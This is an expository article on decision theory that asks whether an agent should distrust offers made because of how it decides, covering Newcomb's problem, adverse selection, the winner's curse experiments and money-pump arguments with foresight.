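# Should an agent distrust offers that exist only because of how it decides?

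## What it means for an offer to depend on how an agent decides

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given what it wants and believes. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. In textbook problems, the outcome usually depends on the agent's choice and on natural events that the choice doesn't affect. For example, packing an umbrella doesn't change whether it rains. But many choices are offered by another agent, who has a reason for offering them. Sometimes the reason is that this other agent knows, or can guess, how the first one decides.

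Philosophers have discussed such offers since the 1920s, mostly to criticize particular decision rules. They agree less about how an agent should respond to one. It could treat the offer like any other, or it could be suspicious simply because it received the offer. Suspicion helps only if the agent can tell these offers from ordinary ones, and a suspicious agent will turn down some offers that would have benefited it.

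### Wants, information and decision procedure

Nearly every offer depends on something about the person who receives it. A baker relies on customers wanting bread. A dealer selling a faulty car relies on the buyer's lack of information, and would not make the offer to someone who had seen the workshop report. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who predicts which box a buyer will pick and decides what to put in each box based on that prediction. Her offer depends on the buyer's decision procedure, which is the method by which the buyer turns wants and beliefs into a choice.

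Separating information from decision procedure takes some care, because a forecaster knows what the buyer is about to do and the buyer may not. Oesterheld and Conitzer address this in a note by having a third party make the forecast, fill the boxes and hand them over closed. The seller never looks inside, so she knows as much about the contents as the buyer does. She still profits, so her profit does not come from private knowledge of what the boxes hold.

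The literature on betting has long made a similar stipulation. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, imagines a "cunning bettor" who knows the odds at which the agent will bet but has no information about the world that the agent lacks. The stipulation is there because, as *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* explains, losing to someone who knows more is no sign of irrationality. The person who drives off in the faulty car may have chosen rationally, given what he knew.

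As a working test, an offer is targeted if the other side would not have made it to an agent with the same wants, means and information who chose by a different rule. The baker's loaf is not targeted, because anyone who is hungry and has the money can buy it. The dealer's car is not targeted either, because he would try to sell it to any equally uninformed buyer. The boxes are targeted, provided that the forecast depends on how the buyer decides, because the seller would have filled them differently, or not offered them at all, for a buyer whose method led to a different choice.

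"Another rule" has to mean a rule that leads to a different choice. Someone who forecasts acts will treat two people alike if they are going to do the same thing, even if they follow different rules. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) makes this point about the predictor in Newcomb's problem.

"Targeted" is a neutral term, and a targeted offer can be good for the agent, as when someone lends money only because this borrower would repay. An exploitative offer is a targeted offer that leaves the agent worse off by its own standards if it accepts. A bargain that looks bad to an onlooker is therefore not exploitative if the agent got what it wanted. The loss may be certain or only on average.

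### Expected utility

The usual way to measure how well an agent does on average is expected utility. The agent gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, for how much it wants that outcome. To calculate the expected utility of an act, it multiplies each outcome's utility by the probability of that outcome if the agent performs the act, then adds up the products.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Suppose passing has a utility of 100 for him, studying lowers his utility by 10, and studying raises his chance of passing from 50% to 90%. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × (−10) = 80. Not studying has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, so he should study.

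The student in the encyclopedia, by contrast, reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not bother. This is an argument from dominance. One act dominates another if it turns out better in every state the world might be in. The argument fails here because whether he passes depends on whether he studies. Dominance is reliable only when the states do not depend on the act, and much of the disagreement over predictors is about what "depend" should mean here.

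### Newcomb's problem

The debate centres on a case that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes and may take the opaque one alone or both. The clear box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The contents of the opaque box depend on a predictor, meaning someone who forecasts the agent's choice better than chance and arranges the payoffs accordingly. She has already put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, or left it empty if she expected the agent to take both. The agent knows all this except what she predicted.

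| | She predicted one box | She predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory values an act by the outcomes the agent should expect, given that it chooses that act. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, calculates these values for a predictor who is right 90% of the time. Given that the agent takes one box, the million is there with probability 0.9, so the act is worth $900,000. Given that the agent takes both, the million is there with probability 0.1, so the act is worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. An agent who follows this theory therefore takes one box.

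Causal decision theory values an act by what it would bring about, holding fixed whatever the act cannot affect. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in the opaque box. If *p* is the probability that the million is already there, taking one box is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is therefore worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is. This is the same dominance argument that misled the student, but defenders of causal decision theory think it is sound here because the agent's choice cannot change the prediction, whereas the student's work could change his result.

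The two rules use different probabilities. The evidential rule uses the conditional probability that the opaque box is full given that the agent takes only that box. The causal rule uses the probability that the box would be full if the agent were to take only that box, which is the same for either act because the act has no influence on the contents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a coin of unknown bias. A first toss that lands heads is evidence that the next one will too, but it doesn't change the coin. Similarly, in Newcomb's problem, taking one box is strong evidence that the opaque box is full but doesn't cause it to be full. Few people ever have to choose between the rules, because the two probabilities usually agree in everyday decisions. Studying, for example, is both a sign that a student will pass and a cause of passing.

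Neal notes that there is still no consensus after 57 years of argument. Part of the disagreement is about whether the case is too fantastic to matter. Nozick thought it crucial that the predictor be almost certain to be right, and presumed that at 60% accuracy everyone would take both boxes. But taking one box has the higher evidential value as soon as the accuracy exceeds 50.05%, and Neal suspects that many people would take one box at 60%. A predictor could reach that modest accuracy by sorting people into categories, by education or medical history for instance, and going by what members of each category had done before. Neal argues that such a set-up is feasible, and that the right choice in it is to take both boxes.

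Predictions based on categories are a problem for the working test. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which a forecaster called Cassandra asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and because nearly all such students take both boxes, Cassandra leaves the opaque box empty. Neal objects that this is no longer Newcomb's problem, because the contestant could have worked out before choosing that the box was empty. But had the contestant been a firm one-boxer, she would have given the same answer, and Cassandra would still have left the box empty. By the working test, then, the offer was not targeted, since it depended on her course of study and not on how she decides.

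Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, formalizes this distinction by treating the agent's decision theory as a variable that may influence the prediction. Let Δ be the rise in the probability of a "both boxes" prediction if somebody switched the agents from the evidential rule to the causal one. If the agents understand their situation correctly, those on the causal rule earn more on average when Δ is below the ratio of the small prize to the large one, here 0.001. Above 0.001, the evidential agents earn more, because they gain an average of Δ × $1,000,000 from the large prize being there more often and give up $1,000.

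For Cassandra's question Δ is zero, however good her record. That seems to me the most useful thing in the model for present purposes

A forecaster's accuracy does not show whether an offer is targeted, since 90% accuracy is compatible with a Δ of 0.8 and with a Δ of zero. Sjölander judges a rule by the average payoff if a whole population had to follow it. A defender of the causal rule can fairly answer that a person facing two closed boxes is not choosing for a population.

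### Money pumps, Dutch books and policies

Newcomb's predictor gives money away. The traders and bookmakers in the rest of the literature are out to take it.

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with what it began with and less money. In Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments*, the standard victim prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Starting with A, he swaps it for C, swaps C for B, and then pays a small sum to swap B for A. *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a dean who has heard that a new professor would rather have a lower rank at a higher salary, and who pockets $20 for changing the contract.

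The pump depends partly on how the victim decides, although, like the baker's trade, it also depends on what the victim wants. Circular preferences are not enough to make it work. The victim must also accept each swap without considering what the trader will propose next. Someone with the same preferences who did consider this might decline to start, and a trader who knew that would have no reason to propose the round trip.

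A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose money whatever happens. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, an agent is 51% confident that a statement is true and 51% confident that it is false. It will pay 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the statement is true, and 51 cents for one that returns $1 if it is false. Exactly one of the bets pays, so the agent spends $1.02 to get back $1. A friendly bookmaker could instead buy both bets from the agent at the same prices, giving it a certain gain of two cents. *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that the agent can also refuse to bet.

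A policy is a plan that fixes in advance what an agent does in every situation it may meet. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe it as a map from observations to actions. An agent that chooses by policy picks the best map and follows it, instead of working out after each observation which act is best given what it has seen. The two methods usually lead to the same act. They can lead to different acts when another party acts on a prediction of what the agent would do in some situation, because the policy then helps determine whether that situation arises.

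### Six answers

On one view, the agent needs only ordinary inference, treating the fact that someone chose to make the offer as evidence of its value. Others hold that foresight is enough, since an agent that knows which offers will follow, and takes its own later choices into account, can avoid a losing series. Critics of causal decision theory blame the rule and would replace it with one that does not make the losing offer look attractive. Its defenders reply that an opponent can rig a problem against any way of deciding, so losing in a rigged problem does not prove the rule wrong. Advocates of choosing by policy would have the agent refuse certain offers, even when accepting would be better at the time, so that people who foresee the refusal will not make them. Some game theorists would let the agent learn from results, moving over many rounds towards whatever has worked best.

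## The case that ordinary inference is enough

The simplest answer is that an agent needs no special distrust. Someone chose to make the offer based partly on what they knew, so the offer is evidence about the thing for sale. A competent agent weighs this evidence like any other and accepts if the deal still looks good. Economists have developed this view in the most detail by studying adverse selection, the tendency of the offers one receives to be worse than average because the other side chose to make them.

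### Used cars

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that adverse selection can destroy a market. In his model, a car's quality *x* is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 2. The car is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer, so every car has a price that would suit both. But only the owner knows the car's quality.

Suppose buyers first offer 1.5, which is what a car of average quality, 1, is worth to them. Owners of cars with quality above 1.5 keep them, so the cars still on sale have an average quality of 0.75 and are worth only 1.125 to a buyer. If buyers cut their offer to 1.125, more owners withdraw their better cars, and the rest are worth about 0.84. At any price *p* up to 2, the cars on sale have an average quality of *p*/2 and are worth 0.75*p* to a buyer, so buyers who understand this never buy. If owners knew as little as buyers, and buyers had enough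 money, every car could sell at a price between 1 and 1.5, with an average gain of half a unit per car.

Akerlof counted that lost gain as a cost of dishonesty. A cheat takes money from his victims and also drives customers away from honest sellers. Guarantees help because they put the risk on the seller, and brand names help because a disappointed customer can stop buying the brand.

The same thing can happen when the buyer knows more than the seller. Older people can judge their own health better than an insurer can, so a higher premium drives away the healthier ones and leaves the insurer with worse risks. Akerlof cited a 1956 American survey in which 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, compared with 31% of those over 65. He was tempted to conclude that insurers were especially wary of older people.

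### The no-trade theorem

In *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982), Milgrom and Stokey proved a more general result about people whose only reason to trade is that they know different things. They begin with a grain trader who receives a private report on the crop halfway through the growing season. Under their assumptions, he can't profit by speculating on the report, because anyone willing to take the other side of his bet would have to ask why he was offering it.

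The theorem assumes that the traders have already made every exchange that could benefit one of them without hurting another, before any private information arrives. None of them likes risk for its own sake. They may disagree about how likely a good harvest is, but they agree on how likely any given report would be if the harvest were going to be good, and how likely it would be if the harvest were going to be bad. When they trade, it is common knowledge that the trade is feasible and that everyone accepts it, meaning that each trader knows this, knows that the others know it, and so on. Under these conditions, any trade that everyone accepts leaves everyone indifferent between trading and not trading. If they all strictly dislike risk, they do not trade at all.

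The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that private reports have come in, it is common knowledge that everyone accepts a particular trade, and at least one trader expects to gain from it. Let *R* be the smallest event that is common knowledge at that point. Before the reports arrived, the traders could have signed a contract to make this trade if and only if *R* occurred. Whatever report a trader might receive within *R*, he would expect the trade to be at least as good as doing nothing, since otherwise its acceptability would not be common knowledge. Averaging over those reports, every trader would have found the contract acceptable in advance, and at least one would have strictly preferred it to doing nothing.

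The contract's payments may vary with the reports as well as with the harvest, but the traders could replace those payments with their average for each kind of harvest. People who agree about the evidence and dislike risk would find the averaged payments at least as good. So a beneficial contract was available before the reports came in, which contradicts the assumption that the traders had already made every such exchange.

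Common knowledge is a demanding assumption, and Milgrom and Stokey use a one-dollar bet to show what happens without it. Call the bettors Ana and Ben. Ben pays Ana a dollar if the outcome is A, and she pays him a dollar if it is B. The outcome is related to a signal between 1 and 5, with these probabilities:

| Signal | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
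| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Ana can tell only whether the signal is in {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5}. Ben can tell only whether it is in {1}, {2, 3} or {4, 5}. Suppose the signal is 3. Ana knows that it is 3 or 4, which makes A two-thirds likely. Ben knows that it is 2 or 3, which makes B two-thirds likely. If they reason no further, both take the bet.

Ana and Ben still want to bet after thinking one step further. Ana can work out that, on his own information, Ben would like the bet whether the signal was 3 or 4, so she seems to learn nothing from his acceptance. But suppose she had learned that the signal was 1 or 2. Ben would refuse if he saw a 1, so his acceptance would mean that the signal was 2, and she would win only a quarter of the time. She should therefore refuse whenever she sees "1 or 2". By the same reasoning, Ben should refuse whenever he sees "4 or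 5". Once Ana realizes this, she knows that the bet can take effect only if the signal is 3, when the odds are even. If she and Ben dislike risk even slightly, they both refuse.

The economist Milton Harris called Milgrom and Stokey's result the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's joke about never joining a club that would have him as a member. The theorem assumes that traders have no reason left to trade except private information, so it doesn't cover someone who sells shares to pay for a house or buys insurance against a fire. It also leaves open why traders would collect private information they can't profit from, and how that information would ever affect prices.

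### Bidding for a company

In an example from *Try to Avoid the Winner's Curse When Negotiating*, by Harvard's Program on Negotiation, a buyer gets a rug for far less than he expected and leaves uneasy, because the seller's agreement suggests that the rug isn't very good. Samuelson and Bazerman (1984), in *The winner's curse in bilateral negotiations*, devised a problem about buying a company to test whether people consider in advance what a seller's agreement would suggest about quality.

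The company is worth *v* to its owner, and every value from 0 to 100 is equally likely. It is worth 1.5*v* to the bidder, who would run it better. The bidder makes a single offer without knowing *v*. The owner knows *v* and accepts any offer of at least *v*.

The owner accepts a bid of 60 only if the company is worth 60 or less to him. Companies bought at that price are worth 30 on average to their owners and 45 to the bidder, who overpays by an average of 15. People tend to miss this because they reason that the company is worth 50 to the owner on average, and so 75 to them, which makes 60 look like a good bid for both sides. More generally, an accepted bid of *b* buys a company worth 0.75*b* to the bidder on average, so the bidder loses an average of a quarter of any positive bid up to 100 that the owner accepts. The arithmetic is the same as in Akerlof's car market. The best bid is zero,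 even though the company is worth more to the bidder than to the owner unless *v* = 0.

Thaler (1988) reports in *The Winner's Curse* that Samuelson and Bazerman gave the problem to 123 people without payment and to 66 others with money at stake. More than 90% of each group made a positive bid, and most bids were between $50 and $75. The people playing for money bid only somewhat less.

*An evaluation of learning in the bilateral winner's curse* (Ball, Bazerman and Carroll, 1991) examined whether practice would help. In an early version of the study, described by Thaler, 69 business students played twenty rounds for money. After each round, a computer showed them the company's true value, whether the owner had accepted, and how much they had gained or lost. Five students learned to bid a dollar or less, starting on average in round eight. The others showed no sign of learning, and the average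 bid rose in the last few rounds.

One possible explanation is that people fail to think about what the owner knows. Charness and Levin (2009), in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, tested this by removing the owner. A computer showed participants 100 cards with values from 0 to 99, then turned the cards face down and shuffled them. Each participant named a bid and picked a card. If the bid was at least the card's value, the participant paid the bid and received one and a half times the value. Otherwise nothing happened. The best bid was still zero.

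Charness and Levin also ran a version with only two values, 0 and 99, each on half the cards. The only sensible bids are 0 and 99, because a bid in between costs more than 0 but wins no extra cards. A bid of 99 has an even chance of gaining 49.5 or losing 99. Since people might avoid bidding zero out of boredom, other groups played with all the values raised by 20, so that the best bid earned a small profit. In total, 388 people took part, each for 60 rounds. The ranges below cover groups that differed in their instructions or the order of their tasks.

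| Card values | Best bid | Average bid | Share of bids that were best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 99 | 0 | 29–39 | 8–40% |
| 20 to 119 | 40 | 63–68 | 2–3% |
| 0 or 99 | 0 | 36–60 | 30–59% |
| 20 or 119 | 20 | 52–55 | 49–58% |

So people still overbid when there is no owner to misjudge. A taste for gambling was not the main cause either. Charness and Levin offered 86 other people the two-value bids as plain lotteries, with the odds and payoffs written out, and about 80% chose the lottery that matched the best bid. Most people could reject a bad gamble when they saw it, but many did not work out that a high bid was one. Charness and Levin conclude that people have trouble reasoning about what they could learn from a future event, such as a winning bid. More detailed instructions with worked examples helped, though many people still bid too much.

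The results also suggest why people learn so little from experience. With values from 0 to 99, participants lowered their next bid 55% of the time after a loss. After a round in which they bought nothing, they were about twice as likely to raise their bid as to lower it. These changes roughly cancelled out, and bids showed no strong trend over the session.

Experts can make the same mistake in unfamiliar settings. Thaler describes an auction experiment by Dyer, Kagel and Levin in which managers of construction firms, who regularly bid for contracts, did no better than students. The experimenters thought the managers had learned rules of thumb that worked in their trade but not in the laboratory.

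Evidence from real auctions is less clear. If several oil companies estimate the value of the same tract, the highest bidder is often the one whose experts were most optimistic. Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen calculated that companies lost an average of $192,128 per lease on 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau used different assumptions about prices and interest and found that the companies made money on the same lease sales. But they also found that 12 of 18 bidders would have earned more by scaling down all their bids.

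### A model of the mistake

*Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) models people who make this error but are otherwise rational. Each player correctly predicts how often the others will take each action, but underestimates how closely those actions depend on what the others know. A used-car buyer, for instance, might know exactly what share of owners will sell at a given price without realizing that those owners have the worst cars.

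In the company problem, a fully cursed bidder knows that the owner accepts a bid of *b* with probability *b*/100, but she thinks the company is worth 75 to her on average whether or not the owner accepts. She therefore chooses *b* to maximize (*b*/100) × (75 − *b*), which gives a bid of 37.5. She expects to gain about 14 but actually loses about 3.5 on average. The model also allows for partly cursed bidders, using a parameter that runs from 0 (rational) to 1 (fully cursed). At one half, the bid is 30.

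Eyster and Rabin's model also predicts trade in markets where the standard analysis predicts none, because cursed buyers don't notice that the goods on offer are worse than average. But it only partly explains the bidding experiments. A bid of 37.5 is close to the average that Charness and Levin found with values from 0 to 99, but well below the $50 to $75 in the earlier studies. With only two values, even a fully cursed bidder should bid zero, but between 41% and 70% of bids were positive. The model also concerns beliefs about other people, and the card task involves no other people. Eyster and Rabin had suggested a looser reading, that people do not look for the connection between value and acceptance. Charness and Levin grant that their results may fit this reading.

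People who ignore selection are open to targeted offers. Suppose an owner knows that his company is worth 20 and looks for a bidder who will reason from the average value. The owner would have no reason to approach someone with the same money and information who would bid zero, so his offer is targeted by the working test. It is exploitative if it draws a bid of 60. But a bidder who works out what the owner's acceptance would imply about the company's value will bid zero and lose nothing, even if he never detects the owner's plan.

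This is the strongest point in favour of ordinary inference, but it only helps people who make the inference, and most of the participants didn't. They would have done better with a crude rule of never bidding. Even with values from 20 to 119, the rule would have cost them little, because the best bid earned only about one unit a round.

### Why the offer came to this buyer

An offer can be suspicious because others have already turned it down. Akkar (2025), in *The (Mis)use of Information in Decentralised Markets*, models a seller who visits buyers in random order until one agrees to his price. No buyer knows how many others have refused.

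Suppose an asset is equally likely to be good or bad, and its seller visits two buyers in random order, stopping when one buys. Each buyer has a private test that is right 80% of the time, and buys only if the result is favourable. The seller visits a given buyer first half the time. Otherwise he reaches her only if the other buyer's test was unfavourable, which happens 20% of the time for a good asset and 80% for a bad one. Overall, he reaches her 60% of the time with a good asset and 90% with a bad one, so the visit alone lowers the chance that the asset is good from 50% to 40%. A favourable test then raises it to 73%, whereas a buyer who ignored the meaning of the visit would say 80%.

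Akkar also finds that better information can reduce the total gains from trade. If extra information sometimes persuades buyers to accept an asset they would have refused, a bad asset that many people have rejected is more likely to reach a buyer whose information looks encouraging. The extra information helps only if that buyer would have been right to buy no matter how many others had refused. Akkar mentions that regulators partly blamed adverse selection for the collapse of HBOS, a British bank that lent to many borrowers whom better-established banks had turned away.

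Some writers apply the idea to almost anything in everyday life that other people could have taken but did not. The one free desk in a crowded library may be under a leaking pipe. Someone entering a chess tournament should expect strong opponents, because weak players tend to stay home. Critics object that such examples treat different failures as one. Nobody with private knowledge offered the desk, and nobody profits when a reader takes it. Most everyday purchases, such as a carton of milk, also leave the buyer better off.

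The defenders reply that they never claimed most trades were bad, only that an option is usually worth less than it seemed before one asked why it was available. They are right, but the critics have a point that different cases need different remedies. A reader can check the ceiling before sitting down, whereas someone buying a used car may need a guarantee or a lower price. What the other side gains also matters. The shop profits from selling good milk, so its willingness to sell is no reason to doubt the milk.

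An offer can even be good news. Pavan and Tirole (2025), in *Knowing your Lemon before you Dump It*, use the term "anti-lemons" for situations in which one side's willingness to deal should raise the other's opinion of the deal. An agent that updates on the offer will then become more willing to accept, while one that distrusts all offers will miss good deals.

But justified suspicion can also do harm. In Pavan and Tirole's version of Akerlof's market, the seller decides how much to find out about the asset before selling it. If buyers expect a well-informed seller, they offer less. The lower price means a bigger loss from selling a good asset by mistake, so the seller has more reason to investigate. When the gains from trade are large, the seller can get stuck in this situation and end up worse off than if buyers had expected an uninformed seller, even if investigating is free. A seller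 can therefore benefit from seeming too busy to have investigated.

### When the choice itself is evidence

In all these cases the agent is estimating a fact that its choice does not affect. Bidding 60 for a company doesn't lower the company's value, and it isn't a sign that the value was low. It only determines which companies the bidder buys. Causal and evidential decision theory therefore agree about what each bid is worth.

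When the seller is a predictor, as in Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, a buyer who follows causal decision theory may know exactly how she fills her boxes and still buy at a loss. He has already learned everything he can about the boxes from the offer, but he still needs to know whether his own choice should count as further evidence about what is inside.

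## The case that looking ahead is enough

Ordinary inference helps a buyer who doesn't know what he is buying, but the victim of a money pump knows both what she is buying and its price. She loses because her preferences are circular, and many philosophers have thought that looking ahead would protect her.

Circular preferences can arise in ordinary ways. Gustafsson describes someone with a sweet tooth who is trying to eat less sugar. She can't taste the difference one lump makes to a cup of coffee, so she prefers two lumps to three, and one lump to two. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three to one. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), describes a longer circle, in which a person compares options in a hundred respects and prefers whichever is better in most of them. With a hundred options, each one after the first can beat the one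 before it in 99 respects, and the first can still beat the last in 99.

### Three trades, three dollars

Let A, B and C be the cups with three, two and one lumps. The coffee drinker prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. Suppose she would pay $1 to swap any cup for one she prefers. She starts with A, and a trader offers her B for A and a dollar, then C for B and a dollar, and finally A for C and a dollar. If she accepts all three offers, she ends up with the cup she started with and $3 less.

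In 1986 the philosopher Frederic Schick objected that this works only if she values each trade separately. Someone who notices the pattern "need not act as if he wore blinders", as Schick put it in a phrase that Rabinowicz quotes. She can decide that the next trade is worth nothing to her and keep her dollar.

The usual way to make this precise is backward induction, which means predicting the last choice first and then working back to the present one. If the coffee drinker reached the third offer, she would have C and have paid $2. No more offers would follow, and she would rather pay another dollar for A than keep C, so she would accept.

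At the second offer, she has B and has paid $1. She knows that if she takes C she will go on to take A, and will have paid $3 in all. If she refuses, she keeps B and has paid only $1. She prefers B to A, and keeping B also costs less, so she refuses. At the first offer, then, she is really choosing between keeping A and paying $1 for B. She buys B and stops, which is an ordinary purchase of something she prefers.

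Adding more options or more rounds doesn't help this trader. As Rabinowicz points out, she correctly foresees where the first trade will lead, so she makes it only if she prefers that result to what she already has.

Schick's remark suggests that the agent refuses the third trade because she can see that she has been going in a circle, which means she lets the past affect her choice. Backward induction is a little different, because it keeps her safe only by making her stop before the third trade. If she got that far, she would accept it, since the first two dollars are gone whatever she does.

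### A trader who repeats his offers

In 1995 Rabinowicz argued that foresight stops the pump, but two years later he found a version that it doesn't stop. The coffee drinker escaped because a refusal ended the series. In the new version, the trader will make three offers whatever happens, and if she refuses one, he will repeat it at the next stage.

Now the outcome depends only on how many trades she makes. With none she keeps A, with one she has B and has paid $1, with two she has C and has paid $2, and with three she has A again and has paid $3. At the last stage she will always trade, because she prefers the next cup and no more offers will follow. Knowing this, she can work out where her earlier choices lead.

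| Her position | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Second offer, having accepted the first | A, $3 paid | C, $2 paid |
| Second offer, having refused the first | C, $2 paid | B, $1 paid |
| First offer | A, $3 paid | C, $2 paid |

In every row she prefers the result of accepting. So she makes all three trades and loses $3, although she foresaw all three offers and could have kept A by refusing them. The same reasoning applies to any number of offers. Refusing now would leave her one trade short at the end, and she always prefers the cup that one more trade would bring. Thirty offers would cost her $30, as long as the payments don't change her preferences.

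This argument requires her to trust her later self a great deal. If accepting is the rational choice, she can reach the second row of the table only by choosing irrationally, and she may doubt that she would choose rationally after that. Gustafsson shows how such doubts can block the pump. Suppose she predicts that if she accepts the first offer, she will foolishly refuse the other two and end up with B. If she refuses the first offer, she expects to choose sensibly and end up with C. She prefers C to B even if C costs a dollar more, so she should refuse. Her expectations are consistent because accepting is then the irrational choice, and she predicts foolish choices only after accepting. The trader therefore fails to bring her back to A.

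Rabinowicz answers that in a short series the agent could treat one lapse as an isolated mistake. Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014), replies that this won't convince an agent who already had little confidence in herself, or who would have to explain away two lapses in a row. Dougherty also accuses Rabinowicz of overlooking the problem, but the passage he quotes is about the standard pump, and it is correct about that pump.

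Dougherty's own pump doesn't require the agent to predict her choices. Jones has one pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate ice cream. She prefers strawberry to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, however much of each she has. An ice-cream seller will let her swap a pint of vanilla and a little money for a pint of strawberry, a pint of strawberry for a pint of chocolate, and a pint of chocolate for a pint of vanilla. If she makes all three swaps, she has the same three pints and less money.

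Whatever she does about the other swaps, she prefers the extra pint of strawberry she gets from the first to the extra pint of vanilla and the little money she gives up for it. The same reasoning applies to the other two swaps, so seeing the overall loss gives her no reason to refuse any one of them. For example, if she is going to make the last two, refusing the first would leave her with two pints of vanilla, one of chocolate and no strawberry, which she likes less.

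Dougherty admits that the argument covers only goods that come in units, and only people whose tastes don't change with the amount they have. It also assumes that accepting one swap doesn't cause Jones to accept the others. If accepting the first would lead her to make all three, and refusing it would lead her to make none, she should refuse. So his pump avoids the question of trust but relies on these other assumptions.

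### Paying at the start

A better approach is to weaken the assumption about trust. In *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (2001), Rabinowicz described a series of choices in which someone with circular preferences passes up free money, even if she doesn't trust herself after an irrational choice. He still thought that taking money from her would require the stronger assumption. *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020), which he wrote with Gustafsson, shows that the weaker assumption is enough for that too.

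The trader now makes his offers in a different order, and the series ends as soon as the coffee drinker accepts one. He first invites her to pay $1 to keep A. If she refuses, he offers her C for A at no charge. If she refuses that too, he offers her B for A, also at no charge.

At the last offer she would take B, because she prefers it to A. Refusing C would therefore leave her with B, and she prefers C to B, so she would take C. This means that if she refuses to pay at the start, she will end up with C. She would rather keep A and lose a dollar than have C, so she pays the dollar to keep the cup she already has.

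The gain is that every move backward induction recommends here would end the series. It is enough to assume that she stays rational, and expects to stay rational, at points she can reach without an irrational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz prove this by contradiction:

1. Suppose that refusing to pay is rational. Then she is still rational when the trader offers her C.
2. Suppose that refusing C is rational as well. Then she expects to go on to take B. But she prefers C to B, so refusing C is not rational after all.
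3. She would therefore take C. But she prefers paying $1 for A to having C, so refusing to pay is not rational either.

The sum can be much larger than a dollar. Suppose she would always pay one cent more to move to the next cup in her circle, however much she has already spent. The trader can draw up a list of about a hundred million offers, each a cent cheaper than the one before. The first is to keep A for $1,000,000.02. By the same reasoning she accepts it, so the trader never makes the other offers.

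A shortsighted person with the same preferences would do better. In the one-dollar version, she wouldn't pay for a cup she already has, and she wouldn't swap A for C, because she prefers A. At the last offer she would swap A for B, which she prefers, at no charge. So the trader profits only if his customer looks ahead, which is the reverse of the standard pump.

The argument has been slow to spread. *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable* (2024) restates it using only one-syllable words, and in it Gustafsson notes that two philosophers writing in 2020 and 2022 had missed the argument.

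One reply is that the coffee drinker should be more careful about where her choices might lead. Under a rule called self-regulation, she avoids, where she can, any option that might end in a result she wouldn't pick if she could choose directly from everything on offer. She would never pick A at $1 when she could have A for free, so she refuses the first offer, ends up with C and pays nothing.

Gustafsson objects that the proof by contradiction still applies to her, and describes a pump that works against the rule itself. Suppose she holds a ticket that gives her A, B or C with equal probability. The trader offers to let her keep the ticket, with no more trades, for $1. If she refuses, the draw takes place, and he offers to swap the cup she wins for the one she prefers to it, for $2. She knows she would accept, so refusing would give her the same equal chances of A, B and C, but cost her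 $2. Both options now lead to something worse than the free ticket, so self-regulation can't rule out either, and she pays the $1.

### Losing without circular preferences

Stable cyclic preferences may be rare, but persistence and upfront payment also work against people without them, some of whom have good reasons for being as they are.

Rabinowicz imagines a man who suspects that someone will brainwash him. The man thinks there is a one-in-five chance that he will be only 50% confident of some claim tomorrow, and that if this happens, the claim will still be 75% likely to be true. A bookmaker offers him two bets today. One costs $1 and pays $5 if his confidence tomorrow is 50%. The other costs $15 and pays $20 if the claim is true, but is refunded if his confidence tomorrow is anything other than 50%. Both bets are fair by his own estimates.

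If his confidence turns out to be 50%, the bookmaker will offer him $10 tomorrow for the second bet, which will then look like a fair price. He will have made $4 on the first bet and lost $5 on the second, for a net loss of $1. If his confidence is anything else, he still loses $1, because he loses that much on the first bet and gets a refund on the second.

He could avoid this by refusing today's bets. But suppose that, whatever he does today, the bookmaker will offer him $10 tomorrow for a promise to pay $20 if the claim is true. The man can foresee that he will accept, and he can do nothing today to prevent it. Today's bets are fair on their own terms, so a bonus of a few cents on each is enough to make him take them. He then loses almost a dollar for certain. Yet he isn't irrational to expect brainwashing, and Rabinowicz concludes that being open to exploitation does not by itself prove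 an agent irrational. Rabinowicz admits that the comparison with circular preferences is imperfect, because the coffee drinker doesn't expect her preferences to get worse.

A more common attitude is ambiguity aversion. If one urn of red and black balls is half red and nobody knows the mixture in another, an ambiguity-averse person would rather bet on the first, whichever colour she is betting on. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) show in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* that she too will pay at the start.

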